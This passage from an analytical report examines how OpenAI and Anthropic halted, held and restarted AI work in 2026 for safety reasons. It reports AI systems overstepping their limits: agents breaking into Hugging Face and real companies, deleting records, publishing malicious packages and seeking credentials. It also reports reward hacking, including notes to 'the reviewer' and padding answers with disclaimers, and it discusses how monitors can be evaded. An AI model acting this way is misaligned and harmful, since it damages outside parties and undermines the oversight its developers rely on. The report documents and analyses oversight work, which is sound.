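Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. It would now commit to pausing only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish safety goals, which it calls a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

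*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The developer that stopped would also lose its place at the frontier, and so some of its ability to study the most capable models. Anthropic's belief in this argument is enough to make it reluctant to stop, whether or not the argument is correct.

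Anthropic had other reasons as well. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the old policy consisted of if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability level. The company found it hard to tell whether a model had reached such a level, because the tests could neither establish a danger nor rule it out. It also argued that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any single company to implement, and that governments had been slow to act. These arguments are about whether the policy could work, and would have some force even if Anthropic had no rivals.

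Outside commentators disagreed about the value of the change. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow in practice. The Tech Trenches post that recounts Kaplan's remark objects that the company will never have to keep a promise to slow down only if every other leading developer verifiably does the same, because one of them will always refuse. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the new version left almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models.

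The purpose of promising in advance is to limit what a company can do later, when stopping has become expensive, though GovAI has a point that a promise everyone expects the company to break is not worth much. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and expected to be worth more than $1 trillion when it went public, so keeping the promise had become far more expensive. The exception for a significant lead may also rarely apply. Amodei has estimated that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and improving security can take more than a month.

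The change removed Anthropic's obligation to pause, but the company can still choose to. Its October prospectus disclosed that it had already chosen to delay a pretraining run, though Zvi read the same document as showing that the company would not slow down on its own. Without a binding promise, outsiders can be less sure beforehand that a developer will wait.

OpenAI made its own allowance for competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did. It revised its Preparedness Framework to add that, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

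OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival releases a dangerous system, while Anthropic's version 3.0 removes the commitment to pause if a rival is merely close behind. But OpenAI's clause could have an effect even if the company never invokes it. A manager who wants to relax an expensive safeguard can point to a rival's release and ask for a review, but would have no grounds to ask under an unconditional rule.

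AI developers face real competition. Yeni Şafak cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and a six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July. Anthropic's sales grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from about 145% in the second. Zvi attributed the slowdown partly to a weak run of models and a strong rival from OpenAI, though he also mentioned claims that demand is seasonal. Still, growth of 47% in a disappointing quarter suggests that a developer can fall behind for a few months without losing its business.

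### The fifth of OpenAI's compute

A developer could protect safety work from these pressures by reserving resources for it in advance. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

The wording allowed the company to keep its promise while giving the team a shrinking share of its compute. Suppose a developer that has secured 100 units of compute promises a team 20% of what it has secured so far. If it later has 1,000 units, it still owes the team only 20, or 2% of the total.

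Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. The report relied on unnamed sources, but Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

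In August 2024, after questions from US senators, Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This is easier to satisfy than a reservation for one team. A filter that stops customers from misusing a product could count towards it, even though the filter does nothing to solve the problem OpenAI founded the team to work on. Without a definition of safety work and published accounts, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.

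More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety work had actually used roughly 6% of its AI-research compute during one sample week that July, as Wang and Soni reported. This figure doesn't show what the company will do next year, and a single week may not be typical. It also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, because the two companies may define both safety work and the total differently. But publishing such a figure regularly, with a fixed definition, would make it harder to deprive a safety team of compute without anyone noticing.

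Instead of reserving a share of their machines for urgent work, developers can give that work priority in the queue, as OpenAI did for its safety and alignment work in August 2026. This shortens waits without keeping machines idle, but it works best for short jobs. A research programme that needs thousands of processors for a year depends on a steady allocation, and managers who have to renew its priority every week may eventually stop.

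### What the code red showed

OpenAI has moved resources much faster when a competitor threatened its main product. Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025 to strong reviews. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, which The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported. He told employees to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better suited to individual users. He postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse.

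Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams, and the people responsible for improving ChatGPT were to hold a daily call. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the extra resources had helped but the code red was not the reason for releasing the model that week. The episode is therefore better evidence that OpenAI could reassign staff quickly than that reassigning them produced the new model.

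OpenAI's leaders could change the company's priorities within days, postpone products that might have earned money and get several teams to accept it. If the Superalignment safety team went short of processors for months, a general inability to reassign resources is therefore not a convincing explanation. The leaders probably gave other uses of the processors a higher priority.

The comparison has limits. The code red lasted weeks, while the 2023 promise would have left every model team with less compute for four years. Engineers can also move between parts of ChatGPT more easily than a product engineer can take up alignment research. The code red mainly delayed products that OpenAI had not yet launched, and it did not stop a large training run. It also came 18 months after the Superalignment team closed, by which time OpenAI had grown a great deal. A fairer test of willingness is how the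 company acts when a safety problem is as visible and urgent as a strong rival model.

### Reasons to keep going

Some of what ties a developer to its plan is worth protecting. Customers need the models they rely on to keep working, and many can leave with little notice. If service is disrupted, the developer could quickly lose the sales that pay for its safety research. Stopping a training run does not have this effect, because existing models stay on sale. Staff also need some continuity, because researchers who change projects every few weeks may finish none of them. This is as much a problem for a safety team that loses people to each new emergency as it is for a product team.

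A badly planned halt can hurt safety research. Anthropic told investors that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training that it may not discover until after release, so researchers learn some things only by studying new models in use. A halt on all internal use would also slow down security engineers, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. These are reasons to exempt some work from a halt, but weaker reasons to start the next training run on time, because researchers can usually keep working with existing models. The 2023 explanation of Anthropic's policy similarly said that the strongest models from one safety level could help the company develop safeguards for the next.

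A developer can also use some of the compute for other work during a halt, which reduces the cost of an idle cluster. Anthropic might replace some of its expensive short-term capacity with machines from a delayed training run. It used about $385 million of short-term compute a week in the third quarter. If a six-week hold let it give up a tenth of that, it would save about $230 million.

A developer that pauses research can shift only some of the freed computing capacity to its customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, Kahn reported. If it stopped all its research at once, it would free about four times as much capacity as its customers were using, and they could hardly take up all of that within weeks. The capacity freed by pausing one pretraining run would be easier to absorb. Some chips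 are also harder to lease out than others. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease than Nvidia's because fewer companies use them, according to UA.News. A developer that wants to be able to stop cheaply therefore has a reason to keep some of its capacity on short contracts, even at a higher price.

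## What did OpenAI halt in 2026, and what let work restart?

In 2026, OpenAI stopped staff from using one model, halted parts of its training twice, held back its largest planned training run and delayed the release of two models. It usually explained what kind of work it had stopped and why, but it often left out the dates. It has not named the people who made these decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states only that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

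### The long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. The model then took actions its users had not authorised, and the company halted internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these kinds of actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI dated 20 July, describes what the company changed before letting staff use the model again.

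Engineers turned the incidents into new tests. They found that models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and trained this model to retain them better. They also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something forbidden. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

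OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. It restored limited access based on this test.

The replay was a sensible but fairly weak check. It covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about. A model's behaviour also varies between runs, as OpenAI acknowledged, so a replay may never reach the action that caused the trouble. The severity ratings are open to argument. One "low-severity" case was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but did no damage because it timed out. OpenAI did not publish a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have kept the model out of use.

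OpenAI has not disclosed when this halt began or how long it lasted. It restored limited access several weeks before 20 July and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time. The halt probably caused little disruption, since staff still had other models.

### The stop on 20 July

On the day OpenAI published that account, it was already dealing with a more serious incident. Fortune reported that during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations earlier in July, its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the incident and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

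OpenAI halted every research cluster run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 20 July it also shut down the container service for training, which lets models run code in compartments separate from other systems. Work on customer products continued, and the halt did not cover models without such tools.

Engineers could apply this broad stop quickly because they only had to know which runs could execute code or reach the internet, not which projects were dangerous. OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to execute code "fairly quickly", in its own words, and then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. It has not published the date of either step.

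The attack took place on 11–13 July, a week before the shutdown. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also began a separate review of how it responds to alignment incidents during training and evaluation.

### The two-week halt in reinforcement learning

OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, extend its monitoring and carry out red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack a company's defences to find weaknesses.

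The exact dates are not public. TechSpot noted in August that OpenAI had not said when the slowdown started or when work would return to its normal pace. OpenAI has since said the halt came after the Hugging Face incident. If the halt began with the shutdown on 20 July, it would have ended on 3 August.

Some reinforcement learning (RL) continued. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for RL experiments on Astra-class models went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures. OpenAI has not explained what the rest was for. Allowing the test runs was reasonable, because engineers can hardly test a secure training environment without training something in it. Because of these runs, compute figures alone cannot show how much ordinary research stopped.

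Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. The earlier halt of the long-running model affected the model's use, not its training.

In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced the two-week halt on 18 August, after it had ended. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI did not publish how many people or processors were involved.

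OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Outside experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Leaving a very large cluster idle for two weeks would cost far more, a few hundred million dollars. Most of OpenAI's cost therefore probably came from delayed research, and the size of that loss depends on what else the machines could do.

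### Restarting one workload at a time

OpenAI began the restart with new rules for the environments where models run. It required stronger isolation for any workload that executes code written by a model. It separated risky workloads from the internet so that one breach should not be enough to get out. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing permissions. Workloads involving Astra or specialised cyber models had to meet the strictest version of these rules.

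Each project had to meet these requirements before it could resume, so some teams restarted while others waited. The restart therefore has no single date, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which let it use its scarce secure capacity to gather the evidence needed for larger runs.

Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous, such as internal use of frontier models and large RL runs. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as its Sol models, which are less capable than Astra. From 7 August, it also required monitoring for every use of Astra with tools.

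The system works in stages to save compute. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the model's reasoning and full sequence of actions. The most serious alerts go to staff, who must halt the activity if they cannot quickly rule out a real problem.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. In reinforcement learning, that inference is the model's attempts at its tasks, which are only part of a training run. Suppose a run spends 60% of its compute on those attempts and 40% on adjusting the model. Monitoring would then add 0.2 × 60%, or 12%, to the compute the run needs. A run with longer attempts would have a higher overhead. Unlike the two-week halt, this overhead continues for as long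 as OpenAI keeps the rule.

### Astra from "cannot rule out" to release

Astra's delay had a different cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. That level covers models that can attack well-protected systems with little or no human guidance. OpenAI has said that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack.

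OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. In a statement quoted by the office of U.S. Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI described "universal monitoring" of all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

This is a clearer example of a rule written in advance than the 20 July stop. The framework required stronger safeguards once OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra could cause harm, so the company acted without waiting for proof. This rule put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. Before the two shuttle accidents, NASA's managers had put it on those who wanted to stop.

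OpenAI reported that in the week after 7 August, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the RL workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, so total allocation fell by only about 2%. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs in those workloads before the new restrictions and about a tenth afterwards.

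Researchers seem to have found other work for the processors very quickly, and OpenAI reported that this matched what staff had described. So restricting Astra probably cost much less than leaving the machines idle would have. The same figures mean that the restriction hardly reduced the total amount of reinforcement learning, because the company did less work with the model it was most worried about and more with the others.

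The data cover one week and only some workloads, so they are too limited to conclude that compute always moves this easily. Astra's allocation had also been unusual before 7 August because much of it went to testing the new defences, and some of the fall may have come from tests finishing.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI still began releasing the model on 3 September. Release required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, so confirming that the model was dangerous did not by itself prolong the delay.

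OpenAI supported this judgement with its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other safeguards, such as filters outside the model, would still have to catch the remaining 8.5%. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that passes tests based on one incident may still fail in a different setting.

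OpenAI restricted the release, at first reserving Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions for a few testers. It warned other customers that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, so releasing the model sooner meant some disruption for them. Astra reached its first customers 27 days after the 7 August announcement, but OpenAI had not published a planned release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

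### The largest run and later launches

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, well after the two-week halt had ended. It has not disclosed when this hold began, but the hold lasted at least ten days, because it was already in place on 18 August. At that point, the company wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead.

OpenAI's stated reasons for ending the hold were narrower than the conditions it had announced. On 1 September it wrote that the run had gone ahead after the new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not say what alignment evidence had led it to proceed, or what level of evidence it had required. The tests of Astra may have been part of that evidence, but the large run was for future versions of the model, which could behave differently. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold, and OpenAI did not say what would allow them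 to proceed.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the pause would affect launches further in the future, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. A hold on new training runs mainly delays later models, so Astra's launch in early September was consistent with a real interruption.

Some online commenters quoted by 刘 described the pause as marketing, or suspected that safety could become a convenient excuse for disappointing training runs. OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. This financial pressure gave it a reason to avoid delays, but also to find a respectable explanation for any it could not avoid. The published compute figures, which OpenAI produced itself, are some evidence against these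 suspicions, because RL use fell just after the shutdown on 20 July and Astra's share fell just after the announcement of 7 August.

Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and TechSpot wondered how far his warning had influenced the decision. OpenAI had already shut down its container service and restricted Astra when the warning became public on 10 August, so the senator's pressure cannot explain those steps. It might have affected the hold on the largest run, or the decision to publicise the slowdown. In a post copied in the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, and that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

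### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's next halt was wider. After a research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, the company stopped the run involved, then other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. OpenAI defined tool use broadly for the halt, according to the Press Trust of India. Pretraining does not normally involve tools, and OpenAI has not made clear whether it stopped any.

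Early news reports tied the halt to a different event. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, placed the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond what users asked of them. The company's later account points to the research model instead. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, five days before the disclosure. The reporters probably treated the announcement as the start, so the public heard about the halt when it was almost half over.

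OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, KQED reported. To test its defences, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. When training resumed, OpenAI barred the models from the internet, according to The Straits Times.

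This was a more demanding exit test than the replay OpenAI had used for its long-running model, because the agents looked for new weaknesses while the replay only repeated old failures. The agents found enough new weaknesses to justify the halt. The work also helped outsiders, because one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by many websites and programs, and its developers released corrected versions.

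OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, The Tribune reported. That does not rule out a route that an agent could exploit with more effort. A longer search might have found one, but each extra day would have delayed the research further. OpenAI has not published how it decided that it had searched long enough.

The September halt was three days shorter than the summer one, although it covered more. OpenAI had already rebuilt much of its isolation and monitoring by then, so engineers may have had less to do. The company may also have been more eager to resume work after losing so much time in the summer.

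OpenAI published the restart date and the test results on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Their review was separate and had not been a condition for restarting.

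### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successors

At the end of September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. OpenAI later confirmed a delay. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report, cites an OpenAI document of 18 November in which the company said it had postponed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria.

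By then OpenAI had moved on to a newer version. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use and for other companies to build into their products. On 23 November it began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. Customers expecting an improved Astra in October therefore got one about two to seven weeks late, depending on which October date OpenAI had planned.

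The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra may have become a cancellation, since a company has little reason to release a model after its successor. OpenAI has not said whether it has. Nor has it disclosed whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of GPT-6.1 Astra, or which test the newer model passed that the older one had failed. Those last two details would help a great deal in judging whether the extra weeks fixed the problem.

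Further delays seemed likely in late November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November for limiting the advance of the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them. Two days later, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were finding some unreleased models harder to control in tests, and that a few might never be released publicly. According to Exame, OpenAI replied that its safety requirements could delay launches, but it had not announced a general suspension of releases or training.

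| Halt or hold | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for restarting or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Unauthorised actions during internal use | Internal use of that model | Start and length not disclosed; limited access returned several weeks before 20 July | New safeguards and a replay of earlier failures; pass mark not disclosed |
| Tool-using inference in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | Frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From about 20 July; end dates not disclosed | Separate review of each workload under new security controls |
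| Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Hugging Face incident | Models intended for deployment | Two weeks; exact dates not disclosed | Stronger research environments, red-teaming and wider monitoring; required test results not disclosed |
| Astra research | Possible Critical cyber capability | Astra workloads below the new security standard | From 7 August; end dates not disclosed | Move to better-isolated environments with full monitoring |
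| Largest planned RL run (hold) | Hugging Face incident and concern about Astra | A run for future versions of Astra | Start not disclosed; ended 28 August | New safety and security requirements; required alignment evidence not disclosed |
| Release of Astra (hold) | Possible Critical cyber capability | The whole model, then mainly its advanced cyber functions | Release began 3 September; original date not disclosed | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient under its Preparedness Framework |
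| Work on the most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and inference with tools; effect on pretraining not disclosed | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Red-teaming by AI agents, repairs and better monitoring; pass mark not disclosed |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (hold) | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests | The planned October release | No release date disclosed; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | OpenAI's safety criteria; details not disclosed |

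## What did Anthropic interrupt in 2026, and how did it reassign staff?

Anthropic threw away part of a training run in February 2026 and moved engineers to security work in April, months before it learned that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers. It halted more work when it found out, and in the autumn it delayed the start of its next model. OpenAI mostly interrupted work that year after a model had misbehaved or shown a dangerous capability.

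### The Mythos rollback and the long hold

In February, while training Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that did not mention a reviewer. Anthropic wrote in its post of 31 August that the model had also found it could collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

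An unnecessary disclaimer does little harm in itself, but a model that learns to impress its graders may keep doing so when that conflicts with doing the work properly.

Engineers returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the environments so it would not learn them again. They lost three days of training and any useful skills the model had gained in that time. At the average H100 price of $2.80 an hour, three days cost about $2 million for every 10,000 GPUs.

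A rollback loses this little work only if someone notices the problem early. If engineers had found the reviewer notes after a month, they would have had to discard a month's work or try to train the habit out of the model. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect the tendency to reward hack until late in training.

The rollback also addressed only two habits. In a later assessment of its models' behaviour, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had sometimes acted recklessly, for example by using low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' credentials.

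Anthropic lost far more time by holding Mythos back. In an October post on X, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay, he claimed more broadly that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

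It is hard to tell how much of those four months was extra delay. The RL run was still going in February, and any new model needs some testing before release. If the ordinary tests would have taken a month, the hold added about three. A hold on release affects sales more than research, because staff can keep using the model internally. But even three months could use up a developer's whole lead over its nearest rival.

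### Freezing the training environments

By spring 2026, Anthropic was building RL environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training runs, and a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. Faulty environments began arriving faster than staff could remove or repair them.

Suppose the system flags 120 environments a week and reviewers can decide 100 cases. The backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 260 after three months. If the company then stops adding and changing environments, so that no new flags arrive, the reviewers can clear the backlog in less than three weeks.

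Anthropic's second reason to stop was its discovery that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. Engineers traced the accident to several faults in the software that ran the environments, and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

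In April, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on all changes to its production RL environments, which it uses to train its real models. It did not say that it had stopped training itself. One group rebuilt the software while the people who had made each environment tested and repaired that environment. Every environment and reward now had to follow an agreed specification, and a repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

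During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only after they were repaired. The figure does not measure how much training the flaws had affected, since a run may use some environments much more than others. But a share that high suggests that the freeze was overdue.

The rebuilt process still depended on people's judgement. Anthropic admitted that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In August, it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

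This mistake is easy to make when many flags are false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and that the monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 90 sound ones. Half the flags are then false. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one in ten of the valid flags, nine flawed environments go back into training, almost as many as the ten the monitor missed. A backlog probably makes such errors more common, because dismissing a flag takes less time than repairing an environment.

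Anthropic also tested the effects of flawed training environments by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

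The experiment supports the decision to stop and repair the environments, but it overstates the risk in a normal run because its model trained on a concentrated set of flawed environments. A normal run mixes these with many sound ones. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, but that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents it found later.

### Moving engineers to security

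Also in early April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that existing access controls and monitoring were not built for.

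Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. If all 150 engineers had spent ten weeks on this work, the total would be about 29 person-years.

They reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. They set the computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief to send weights out and for a model to reach the internet. They also required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

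Anthropic required each team to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Teams that finished early could go back without waiting for the slowest one. This method improved on Microsoft's Windows security push, which had no agreed standard for ending. But Anthropic's August post did not include the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

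The effort missed evaluations, especially those run in other organisations' environments. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of unauthorised access. In August it found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed.

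All four occurred in exercises that the same outside partner had built. In each, Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did on the real internet |
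|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in January 2026 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |

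The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Reviewing a sample of transcripts was a poor way to find such rare events. The three incidents Anthropic reported in July consisted of six runs. If each run is one of the 141,000 transcripts, a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

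Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in its transcript with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

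Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that the systems were real, and had recklessly accepted harm to finish a task. A halt therefore has to do more than fix a misconfiguration. Closing the connection prevents one kind of harm, but a model that is willing to attack real systems would still be willing to do so when work resumed.

### What stopped after July, and what resumed

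After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added an automated classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

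Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. A search of recent internal evaluations found various faults in the isolated environments, some of which models had used, but found no case of a model compromising an outside system. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its internal evaluations but was still correcting these faults.

Outside testers have to meet a longer list of conditions. By default, their environments must have no internet connection except to the model itself, and they must verify this before every evaluation. They should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. They also have to check that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks for another way in. In the prompt, they must instruct the model not to use the internet,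 whereas before they only told it that it had no access. External tests had resumed under these rules by the end of August.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Engineers modified the new classifier for use in training, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier flags it may learn to avoid detection. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review and others an updated classifier.

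Anthropic therefore restarted most of this work once containment had improved, while it was still studying why the models had misbehaved. That was defensible, because it needed evaluations to learn more about the models, and a well-sealed environment limits the damage they can do. But in a later simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time.

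The new monitors performed better. The live ones reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents, which makes Anthropic's first line of defence much stronger than it was in July. The second line, a set of monitors that reads the model's reasoning afterwards, can fail in the same way as the model it is checking. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that nothing was real.

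### Pretraining waits until January

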